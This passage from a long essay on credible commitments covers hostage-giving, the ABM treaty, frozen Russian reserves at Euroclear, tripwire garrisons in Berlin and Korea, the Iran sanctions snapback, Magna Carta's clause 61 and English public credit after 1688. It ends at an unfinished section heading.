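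Stephen could not bring himself to do it. William eventually went home to his family, and in old age he governed England as regent for the young Henry III. The story comes from a biography that William's family commissioned after his death, more than sixty years after the siege, so the dialogue may be embellished.

Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much John valued his son William. But John may have loved the boy and guessed correctly that Stephen would not kill a child. John's reply doesn't settle the question, because a loving father also had reason to pretend that killing the boy would achieve nothing.

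In this case King Stephen was the stronger party and held the hostage. John could not take William back, but that wasn't enough to make John surrender. Friedman argues that Stephen might have done better with a reputation for carrying out threats even after they had stopped serving any purpose. But parents are less willing to give a child to a man known to kill readily.

A hostage therefore shifts the need for credibility from the giver's promise to the holder's threat. The giver has to believe that the holder would carry out the threat despite preferring not to. This is even harder to believe when the giver is the stronger side, since a small ruler who kills a great king's son can expect the king's army to attack.

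### How often the stronger side gave hostages

Ancient records suggest that the stronger side usually took hostages and gave none. *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World* finds that governments exchanged hostages when they were about equally powerful, but that in most recorded cases only one side gave them. Rome took hostages from many defeated peoples, and no surviving evidence shows it exchanging them as an equal.

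The medieval pattern is less clear. *The Hostages of the Northmen* (Olsson, 2019) summarises Kosto's survey of 325 cases between 500 and 1000, and reports that exchanges were far more common than one-sided giving, which happened mainly when one side had lost. A change in power could also reverse who gave hostages to whom. Lavelle's *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England* repeats Kosto's observation that the Franks mostly received hostages until about 840 and afterwards gave them to the Vikings. None of these works gives a count by relative strength, but they offer little sign that stronger rulers regularly gave hostages to weaker ones without getting any in return.

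Pride was probably one reason strong rulers were reluctant to give hostages. An early Irish law code ranked rulers partly by the hostages they held. After a treaty in 1209, King John of England displayed two Scottish princesses at his court to show his dominance over their father. A strong ruler who gave hostages risked looking like a subject, even if he intended to keep his promise and get them back.

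There were exceptions when the weaker side had a temporary advantage. After killing Julius Caesar in 44 BC, his assassins took refuge on the Capitoline Hill in Rome. Mark Antony was consul and his ally Lepidus had troops nearby, but the assassins refused to come down until both men had given them a son as a hostage. Antony and Lepidus could not easily recover the boys by force without endangering them. The arrangement worked, and Antony's son came to no harm. But it protected the assassins only while they had the boys, and two years later Antony helped to destroy their army at Philippi.

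Rome gave hostages in 321 BC, after the Samnites, a people of southern Italy, trapped a Roman army at the Caudine Forks. According to the Roman historian Livy, parts of whose account modern historians doubt, Rome then repudiated the peace, and later captured the town where the Samnites were keeping the hostages and freed them. Samnite custody had stopped Rome from taking its men back only until Rome could use its army again.

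A hostage may be too small to secure a promise, even if its holder is certain to carry out the threat. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells, the gods want to tie up the giant wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he can't break the fetter. No higher power can enforce this promise, so Fenrir demands that the god Tyr put a hand in his mouth. The gods decide that keeping Fenrir bound is worth the loss of the hand, so they leave him tied up and he bites it off.

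### Populations without a missile shield

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities even after suffering an attack, each in effect held the other's population hostage, without anyone being handed over. A government that started a war would put its own people at risk. Schelling compared this balance to the ancient exchange of hostages.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

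A government might promise not to shield its own people from nuclear attack because a shield could make launching a surprise attack more attractive. Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and an enemy destroys 900 of them in a first strike. A shield that can stop 100 warheads would have been of little use against the original force, but it might protect the attacker from all those that remain. Without it, the attacker has to expect up to 100 nuclear explosions on its own territory.

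While the treaty lasted, practical obstacles did much to stop either government from rescuing its hostages. A nationwide defence needed large radars, which took years to build and were visible to satellites. The other side could respond by building more warheads, probably at lower cost. The legal barrier was much weaker, since either government could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

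The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. President George W. Bush said the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with small arsenals. The two superpowers had been roughly equal when they made the treaty, but the Soviet Union had since collapsed, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for the withdrawal. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect.

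But American cities remained hostages after the United States left the treaty. It has since installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop an attack by Russia, which has well over a thousand deployed warheads. The cities are still vulnerable because Russian missiles can reach them, whatever the United States has promised. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, which suggests that the United States would still like to end this vulnerability.

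### Russia's frozen reserves

Assets can become hostages even if their owner never offered them. Before 2022, Russia's central bank kept much of its reserves in Western countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the G7 group of rich democracies froze about €300 billion of Russian assets. The largest share is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and cash for other financial institutions.

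The reserves did not deter the invasion. A stake can deter only someone who knows it is at risk, and Western governments had threatened severe sanctions without publicly singling out the reserves. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that nobody could have predicted the freeze. Even a clear warning might have failed, since President Vladimir Putin may have valued control of Ukraine more than the money.

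Russia is far stronger than Ukraine, but it can't use its army to recover money held by Euroclear, a Belgian company, so it has gone to court. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court upheld the Russian central bank's claim against Euroclear for 18.2 trillion roubles (about $251 billion), according to the Russian state agency TASS in *Euroclear refuses to unfreeze Russian Central Bank’s assets* (2026). Euroclear kept the assets frozen and said it did not recognise the court's jurisdiction. It later sued in Belgium to block the ruling, The Moscow Times reported in *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). It also appealed in Russia and lost, according to the Macedonian news site denar.mk in *ЕУ профитира од замрзнатите руски средства, заработиле 6,6 милијарди евра*.

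Russia once had an easier way to get the money back, because the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote and a single friendly government could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. In September 2026 the Russian central bank challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). At the end of that month Euroclear still held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets, including some private property, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Euroclear хранил на своем балансе 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026).

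Money differs from a human hostage in that the holder would like to keep it. TASS reported that by May 2026 Euroclear had already passed €6.6 billion of the income from the frozen Russian assets to Ukraine. The EU also considered using the assets themselves to finance a loan to Ukraine, but Belgium objected that it might have to repay Russia if a court later ruled against the scheme. In December 2025 EU leaders decided to borrow the money on the markets instead.

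The party holding the assets is also exposed. In November 2026 Euroclear's head, Valérie Urbain, warned that handing over about €185 billion in Russian assets, more than 80 percent of the company's balance sheet, could bankrupt it, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). Moscow can also retaliate by seizing assets that Euroclear's clients and other Western investors still have in Russia. Each side therefore holds some of the other's property, although neither agreed to an exchange.

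EU leaders have said that Russia's frozen assets should stay frozen until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine. However large the sum, the assets give Russia a reason to make peace only if it believes Europe would then return them.

A state that plans to break a commitment can also move its wealth out of reach first. Russia partly did this in the years before the invasion by shifting reserves into gold and Chinese currency, and roughly half of its reserves escaped the freeze.

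## Tripwires: small forces and automatic penalties

A hostage deters only if the giver expects the holder to harm it, and King Stephen could not bring himself to kill a boy he held hostage. A tripwire is meant to remove that later decision by making the response to an event, such as an attack on a garrison or a breach of a treaty, as hard to stop as possible.

### The garrison in West Berlin

During the Cold War the United States, Britain and France kept about 12,000 soldiers in West Berlin, an enclave of some two million people deep inside communist East Germany. The Soviet army could have overrun them quickly. The United States had promised to defend the city, but a war over it might have turned nuclear, and Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that an American president would take that risk.

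*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, discusses threats like this one, which can easily look like bluffs. Everyone expects a country to defend its own soil, but a promise to fight for someone else's needs something more to make it credible. The garrison made the promise credible because its soldiers could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". Schelling thought that the government could not then back out gracefully, because American pride, honour and reputation would be at stake.

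The theory depends on four conditions. The attacker must be unable to take the city without killing the soldiers. Their deaths must make doing nothing worse for the protector than fighting. The attacker must know this, and must expect to lose more in the resulting war than it would gain from the city. Suppose conquest is worth 10 to the attacker, and a war with the protector would leave it 30 worse off. It will attack if it puts the chance of intervention below 25 percent. A garrison that raises that chance from 10 to 90 percent would therefore prevent the attack, but raising it only to 15 percent would not.

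### From defending an ally to restraining oneself

The Berlin garrison bound the United States to an ally by threatening a third party, the Soviet Union. In a promise of restraint, the stronger party instead promises not to attack or exploit the people it is dealing with. The Soviet Union would have set off the tripwire in Berlin, and the United States could not have prevented this once its soldiers were in the way. A party that promises restraint would set off the tripwire itself, so it can choose when to do so and look for a way around it. The response also has to hurt that party, so somebody else must be able and willing to deliver it.

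The idea of settling the response in advance carries over. One method is to put other countries' soldiers in the stronger party's path. In January 2026, after President Trump had threatened to take Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, several European countries sent small contingents there. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said they were meant to deter the United States from seizing the island before anyone could react. But OPB's *European troops arrive in Greenland as talks with US highlight ‘disagreement’* (2026) reports that European military officials had not suggested that they were trying to deter an American move.

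Even if the contingents were a tripwire, the weaker side's friends had put them there, so the United States wasn't binding itself. To bind itself, a strong state would have to consent to such a garrison or accept a penalty that applies by rule if it breaks its commitment. It could even arrange for a breach to degrade its own assets automatically.

### Korea and Belgium

American forces in Korea provide a rare comparison, because the size of the deployment changed sharply within about a year. In March 1949 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American soldiers were there. Kim put the number at up to 20,000, compared with a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused, partly because the American troops would interfere. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained.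 American officials described the remaining force as a tripwire.

Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950. He still worried about American intervention, but Kim assured him that the war would be over within days, and Stalin insisted that the Americans must not have time to organise a response. North Korea attacked in June. The United States intervened within a week, for reasons that had little to do with its few advisers in South Korea. A threat to intervene would therefore have been true, but the small force still failed to deter the attack. An attacker who expects to win before help arrives may hope that the protector will decide that reversing the conquest is not worth a war.

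Other factors could also explain the difference. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that seemed to leave out South Korea, although Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. North Korea's army had also grown stronger, with Soviet weapons and Korean veterans of the Chinese civil war. The troop reduction probably helped change Stalin's mind, but the records do not show that it was enough on its own.

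Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 supports the same argument more weakly. Germany's plan required its army to cross Belgium quickly, defeat France and then turn on Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would certainly succeed against the Belgian army alone, but would be very difficult if British troops were already there. He had assumed that a British force of 100,000 could hardly land in the first days of a war. A large British army already in Belgium might therefore have deterred Germany, but a token force probably would not have. Belgium's neutrality would have made a peacetime deployment politically difficult, and Britain sent neither force, so this remains untested.

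Even in Berlin, it is doubtful that the tripwire prevented an attack. Records opened since the Cold War contain no sign that Stalin in 1948, or Khrushchev later, planned to invade West Berlin. In 1961 the communist governments discussed how to stop East Germans from leaving, and chose to close the border. A defender of Schelling can reply that leaders seldom plan an attack they already consider hopeless. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a plan whether the tripwire deterred Soviet leaders or they had no interest in invading.

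### Do soldiers' deaths force a government to fight?

American governments have sometimes lost troops without escalating. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 men, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its forces after American peacekeepers were killed in Beirut in 1983 and soldiers were killed in Mogadishu in 1993. But when an attack killed eight Americans at Pleiku in South Vietnam in February 1965, the United States bombed the North within hours. President Johnson's advisers had already been arguing for bombing, so the deaths gave the government an occasion to escalate rather than forcing it to.

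Survey experiments can separate the effect of troops from the effects of other differences between crises. The political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave described one in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They showed 1,200 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 features.

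| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for American intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No troops | about +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | about +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 points |
| Even odds of success | Near-certain success | about −6 points |
| Probable failure | Near-certain success | about −15 points |
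| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 points |

The presence of troops mattered less than the chances of winning the war and the losses it would bring. An attacker strong enough to make intervention look bloody could outweigh the garrison's effect several times over. But in these scenarios the aggressor had not attacked the American troops, so Ward and Musgrave tested only whether a garrison matters before any of its soldiers are killed.

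Later experiments tested responses to hypothetical attacks on the troops. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports that such attacks on American contingents abroad increased support for escalation only modestly, and that the pattern looked more like a desire for revenge than concern for reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023), which combines randomised feature lists with written crisis stories, concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

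A survey about the South China Sea found more support for using force. The researchers, in an article reproduced by Vandenbroeck, say they asked 2,000 ordinary Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier near an ally's coast. Half read that 250 sailors had died and half that nobody had. Support for striking back at Chinese naval and air forces was 57 percent with the deaths and 51 percent without them, with a margin of error of three points. Members of the public were more likely to call reputation an important reason than revenge, the reverse of the pattern in the 2021 experiments, though people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

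The deaths themselves again added only about six points. Schelling could still be right that attacking American forces matters, because even respondents who weren't told of any deaths read about an attack on an American ship. Measuring that effect would require a third group who read that China had attacked only the ally. An earlier experiment by Michael Tomz also gave some support to the theory. People who had read that 20 Americans had already died disapproved more of a president who threatened to expel an invader and then backed down.

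These effects would matter most to an attacker who was nearly undecided. In the example above, a rise in the chance of intervention from 22 to 28 percent would change the attacker's decision, though a six-point rise in public support need not raise that chance by six points. Presidents can ignore the polls or change them by how they describe an attack. The experiments are evidence against the idea that a few deaths make war automatic, but they are weaker evidence about whether a wary opponent would risk an attack.

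### Leaders who avoid their own tripwire

A government that fears its soldiers' deaths will drag it into war can try to prevent those deaths. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders recognised that deaths might limit their options and took steps to make both deaths and further escalation less likely. There is also little evidence that the Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy administrations had sent small contingents to Europe to act as tripwires.

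Hobbes's objection applies here too, because whoever stations the soldiers can usually move them. A tripwire adds little to a promise unless its owner fears setting it off, but that fear also gives the owner a reason to withdraw it. Allies would notice a withdrawal, however, and an attacker might take it as permission. In August 1961, days after the border closed, Kennedy sent about 1,500 more soldiers to West Berlin to reassure its people. This increased the number of Americans who could die in a war over the city, which he wanted to avoid.

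Slack (2018) gives the fullest defence of tripwires in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, arguing that they work under certain conditions, even without nuclear weapons. He argues that killing a country's uniformed soldiers inflames nationalism there, and that attackers understand this danger because nationalism exists everywhere. But the protector also needs what he calls the capacity to escalate, meaning enough additional forces that it can bring in after the fighting starts. The attacker then has to expect a long war or the eventual loss of whatever it seizes.

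Slack compares Cyprus, American ships and aircraft around Taiwan, and French deployments in Chad, which changed repeatedly between 1978 and 1987 as France tried to hold back Libya. He uses Cyprus to show how a tripwire fails when the state that placed it cannot send reinforcements. Taiwan fits his theory better. Slack and Vandenbroeck both note that Mao Zedong ordered his forces to avoid attacking Americans directly in the crises of the 1950s, though Mao may have feared the American navy more than the American public's reaction to an attack.

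Sceptics and defenders of tripwires both expect a small force to fail if no substantial force can follow it in time. They disagree about whether its troops' deaths would reliably bring in the larger force, and the surveys support the sceptics on that point.

Slack also concedes that determined attackers turn to methods that don't set off the tripwire. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 and the closing of the border in 1961 both put pressure on the city without attacking its garrison. This weakness matters even more for promises of restraint, because a stronger party that has promised not to invade can still buy up a neighbour's ports, cut off its fuel or move a border fence a little at a time.

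### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

A penalty can also take effect automatically under a rule, without soldiers. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. The other parties worried that Iran might cheat once the sanctions were lifted. Reimposing them would normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, and Russia or China might well have vetoed the move.

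The negotiators solved this by reversing the question. Under the procedure, or "snapback", in Resolution 2231, the Council votes on whether to continue the relief, and sanctions return unless it agrees to do so. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and works as follows:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
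2. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

A veto helps the accuser, because one permanent member of the Security Council can block the continuation of sanctions relief even if the other 14 members want it. To limit the damage to outsiders, returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had properly signed while the relief lasted. Without that protection, fear of a snapback might have kept companies out of Iran and deprived the country of the benefit it was bargaining for.

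France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, which also got only four votes, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The central part of the design worked, because Russia could not use its veto to stop them.

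The snapback worked much less well as a deterrent. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, as France told the Council, despite the constant threat of renewed sanctions. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, so much of what Iran stood to lose (B, in the terms used for bonds) was already gone before the breach.

The European governments also waited about six years to use the snapback. Iran had warned, in a statement that the resolution notes, that it would treat a snapback as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The penalty was automatic only after a government gave notice, which was a difficult political decision because it would probably end the deal. Each violation seemed too small to justify that.

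The Europeans eventually acted because their power to restore sanctions was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. Britain said it had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. An approaching deadline can make a threat more believable, but it also forces the holder to choose between carrying out the threat and losing the power to do so.

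### What the automatic trigger could not control

Russia and China maintain that the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they used this position to block the work needed for enforcement. The snapback had formally restored the Council's Iran sanctions committee, but the committee had no chair, and its panel of experts had no members because Russia and China had rejected the candidates.

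The dispute then spread to unrelated business. By August 2026 the Council had still not agreed who would lead any of its committees that year, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). In September Russia's envoy said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed extending the expert panel for another year, although 11 members voted for it. Britain replied that the sanctions still bound every member state, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

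The negotiators had made sure that no veto could block the trigger, but the monitoring could still be vetoed. Governments that accept the sanctions can still apply them, while those that reject them have little reason to fear exposure by UN experts. Even when a penalty is imposed automatically, people still have to enforce it by inspecting cargoes and freezing accounts.

The snapback is also a poor model for restraining a powerful state, because it put Iran's sanctions relief at risk and nothing of America's. As a participant, Iran could apparently have given notice of American violations, but the only penalty available would have fallen on Iran.

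The reversed vote could in principle bind a great power too. Suppose the United States accepted trade penalties that would begin after a breach unless the UN Security Council voted to suspend them. It could not use its veto to stop the penalties, because stopping them would require passing a resolution. But other governments would still have to impose them, and the United States could threaten each government separately. The United States would also have to agree to the rule beforehand.

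### Who may pull the trigger

Resolution 2231 let any one participating state start the snapback countdown, and required only that it believe there had been a serious breach. Britain relied on that wording in 2025. The rule avoids a long argument about evidence, but states argue instead about who counts as a participant. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use the snapback. Most Council members considered that it had lost the right, and the Council's presidents declined to act. Russia used a similar argument against the Europeans, telling the Council that they had lost the right to invoke the snapback because of their own violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

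Letting more parties trigger the penalty raises the chance that a real breach is punished, but also the chance of a false alarm. Suppose three observers judge independently, each with a 50 percent chance of reporting a real breach and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that never happened. With the payoffs of the trust game, and no chance of recovering what is lost, the bond formulas give the following limits on the penalty.

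| Reports needed | Real breach sets off penalty | False alarm sets off penalty | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty the stronger side would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 14.3% | 9.6 | 35 |
| Two of three | 50% | 0.7% | 14.2 | 690 |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 56 | 40,000 |

Requiring two reports seems attractive if the parties can make the penalty as large as they like, since honest parties are then rarely penalized. But the size of a penalty often depends on what is available. With a penalty worth 12, only the rule that lets any one observer trigger it would deter cheating. Observers are also rarely independent. Three allied governments that share intelligence may all make the same mistake, and governments that depend on the stronger party may all stay silent.

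The party that makes a promise is often the most convenient observer of whether it is kept, because it has the best information. But a party that measures its own compliance can avoid the penalty by measuring badly. The capability thresholds that AI companies set for their own models raise this problem, since the company usually runs the tests.

### False alarms and overrides

Even a small yearly risk of a false alarm adds up over a long commitment. A tripwire with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each year has an 18 percent chance of at least one in ten years and a 45 percent chance in thirty. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm, and an automatic response would have started a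 nuclear war.

An override can make a tripwire workable, even though it seems to defeat the purpose. No size worked for the earlier bond, which a cheat would lose 80 percent of the time and an honest party 35 percent of the time. If an independent review cancels 80 percent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10 percent of the justified penalties, a cheat's risk of losing the bond falls to 72 percent and an honest party's to 7 percent. Any bond between about 10.8 and 71 will then work. The override makes a credible promise possible here because the stronger side would have refused to take part without it.

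The effect of a review depends on who controls it. If the stronger party can cancel justified penalties as easily as mistaken ones, the threat disappears. Under Resolution 2231, the state that gave notice could stop the 30-day countdown by telling the Council that the problem had been resolved, and the Council could stop it by voting to continue the relief. Iran could do neither alone. It could only try to persuade that state or the Council, which was roughly the purpose of the 30 days.

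A thirty-day review is short enough for a dispute about uranium, which takes time to enrich, but it would have been too long for Kim Il Sung's invasion of South Korea, which he had promised Stalin would succeed within days. When the stronger party could achieve its aim during the review, the penalty has to begin before the review does, so an honest party will sometimes be penalized until the review clears it.

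### Faked triggers

Someone who benefits from the penalty may also stage the event that sets it off. For example, an outsider who wants to start a war might attack a garrison while wearing another country's uniforms. Similarly, if the stronger party's promise lapses when the other side misbehaves, the stronger party can fake that misbehavior to escape the promise.

In 1932 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Finland, later extended to 1945. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had shelled the village of Mainila, on the Soviet side of the border, and killed Soviet soldiers. Most historians think the Soviets staged the incident. Two days later the Soviet government declared itself free of the pact, claiming that Finland had violated it, and on 30 November Soviet forces invaded.

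Finland proposed a joint inquiry into the shelling, and the Soviet government ignored the offer. A pact that neither side could leave until neutral observers had visited the site would have made the pretext harder to use. It might have kept Moscow from claiming that Finland had released it from its promise, though it would hardly have stopped an army already at the border.

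## Constitutional limits that a ruler places on itself

King John of England let his opponents judge whether he had kept his word, unlike the Soviet government, which decided for itself that Finland had broken their pact. After rebel barons captured London, John made peace in June 1215 by granting Magna Carta, a charter that limited his power to tax, imprison and dispossess his subjects. The barons relied on one clause, now numbered 61, to make him keep the rest.

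### The twenty-five barons

The Magna Carta Project prints the clause in Latin and English. It set up the following procedure:

1. The barons chose twenty-five barons to guard the charter.
2. If the king or his officials broke it, the complaint went to any four of the twenty-five.
3. The four asked the king to put the matter right. He had forty days to do so.
4. If he did nothing, the four referred the case to the full group, which decided by a majority of those present.
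5. The twenty-five, with "the commune of the whole land", could then seize the king's castles, lands and possessions until they were satisfied. They had to spare the royal family, and to obey the king again afterwards.

John gave anyone permission to swear to help the twenty-five barons against him, and promised to compel the unwilling to swear. According to Magna Carta 800th's *The 25 Barons of Magna Carta*, the barons adapted the idea from distraint, a common-law remedy in which someone seizes another person's goods and keeps them until he does what he owes.

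The castles resembled a bond, except that John kept possession of them. The barons would have had to besiege the castles to seize them, so the penalty for a breach was a return to the civil war that the charter was supposed to end. A separate agreement gave the barons actual security by leaving London in their hands and the Tower of London with the Archbishop of Canterbury, but only until 15 August.

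The trigger was also badly designed, because the twenty-five barons who judged whether John had broken the charter could gain from ruling against him. He had taken land from several of them. In the weeks after the peace he ordered the return of many estates, and the claims of great lords got the most attention. The Magna Carta Project considers it unclear how far the twenty-five were involved in these returns, since John may sometimes have acted before they could. He complained that the barons had made themselves judges in their own cause, and Temple Church's *Magna Carta* concedes that the complaint had some merit.

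John had promised never to seek a release from the charter, and had agreed that any release he obtained would be void. But in July he secretly asked Pope Innocent III for one, according to Spartacus Educational's *Magna Carta*. The Pope had been his feudal overlord since 1213 and had made no promise to the barons. He annulled the charter on 24 August, ten weeks after John granted it, saying the barons had extracted it by force. The barons had meanwhile refused to give up London, and by September the two sides were at war.

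John died in 1216, and the regents for his young son Henry III reissued the charter without clause 61. In 1225 Henry confirmed it in return for a tax on his subjects' movable goods. The practice of accepting limits in return for money lasted much longer than clause 61's threat to take the king's castles.

### Credible debts after 1688

The best-known case of a ruler gaining from constitutional limits is also English. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Dutch prince William of Orange landed with an army and James II fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary on conditions. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that these conditions made the Crown's promises to its creditors believable for the first time.

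North and Weingast think that during a major war, the wish to borrow again is no longer enough to make a king repay his loans, because he may lose his throne and so cares little about future borrowing. If he puts his chance of survival at 40 percent, that is well below the 58 percent that honesty required in the repeated trust game. Kings also defaulted when they found a better lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants began operating there on a larger scale.

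The Stuart kings had earned their reputation as unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt, an episode known as the Stop of the Exchequer.

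After 1688 the English king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament could audit his spending. He also lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders incorporated as the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest on old loans, it would have had trouble drawing on new ones.

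| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | none made |
| 1694–95 | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

These figures are North and Weingast's, and the interest rates come from selected loans. Debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent in nine years. A government that suddenly wants to borrow much more would normally have to pay a higher interest rate. The rate fell instead, so they infer that lenders thought the risk had fallen. Giving up powers made the Crown stronger, because the borrowed money helped William fight France.

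William accepted these limits as part of a bargain, but North and Weingast write that Parliament's side forced the new institutions on the Crown, often violently. They think that if the kings had commanded a standing army, England might have developed more like France or Spain. The case is therefore better evidence that limits can benefit a ruler than that rulers will choose them.

### How quickly lenders responded

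The fall in interest rates took about forty years, which is slow if lenders were responding to a constitutional change in 1689. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that rates stayed high and volatile during that time, partly because of war and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. The paper concludes that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

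Interest rates in London had also been falling before the Revolution. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman 2022) uses loan contracts from 1638 to 1683 to show that the borrowing costs of the Corporation of London, the city's government, fell in parallel with Amsterdam's and briefly reached 4 percent in 1680. Some of the later decline in royal rates may therefore have come from a general fall in interest rates. But the comparison also shows how little lenders trusted the Crown, which paid 14 percent in 1693, five years after the Revolution.

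Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are the wrong thing to measure. A higher rate gives a distrusted king more reason to default, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending less and for shorter periods, and the loans they refuse to make leave no rate to observe. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. The cost of these loans fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699.

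A debt that existed before and after the Revolution avoids some of this difficulty. Investors traded the claims left over from the Stop of the Exchequer, on which the Crown had gone years without paying interest. Li (2019) reports in *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* that when Parliament authorised payments to resume, the yield buyers demanded fell below what it had been when Charles II was paying. Investors considered the same claims safer with Parliament behind them.

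### Who held the veto

Requiring Parliament's consent protects creditors only if its members want to repay them. Most members were landowners, who paid the land tax that serviced the debt and could have gained from a default. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) attributes the Crown's good credit to the Whig party, in which landowners supported the financiers' claims in return for the financiers' support on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession.

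The Whigs' rivals, the Tories, disliked the debt and the land tax. When a Tory ministry took office in 1710 and then won a landslide, the price of Bank of England stock fell by 20 percent in about four months, and the government had to pay more for new loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company, a change that Stasavage describes as unilateral. Interest rates fell after the Whigs took full control in 1715. Peace had also returned by then, but Stasavage notes that rates were lower than in earlier periods of peace. His statistical analysis links Whig control to lower rates after allowing for inflation and the amount borrowed, though it has few observations. In a later article, *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), Stasavage dates the consolidation of the financial revolution to 1715.

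Creditors didn't always need the Whigs to control both houses of Parliament. From 1701 to 1708 the party had a majority in the House of Lords but not in the House of Commons, and interest rates were fairly low. Stasavage's explanation is that the Bank already had the legal power to interrupt payments to the government, and the Lords could block its removal without the Commons.

The same institution can even make default easier. In 1715 some French ministers proposed that the Regent, who governed for the young Louis XV, summon the Estates General, the national assembly. Stasavage reports that they wanted its help in repudiating the royal debt. Government creditors were poorly represented in the assembly, so giving it a veto would have done little to protect them.

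### Taxes with an expiry date

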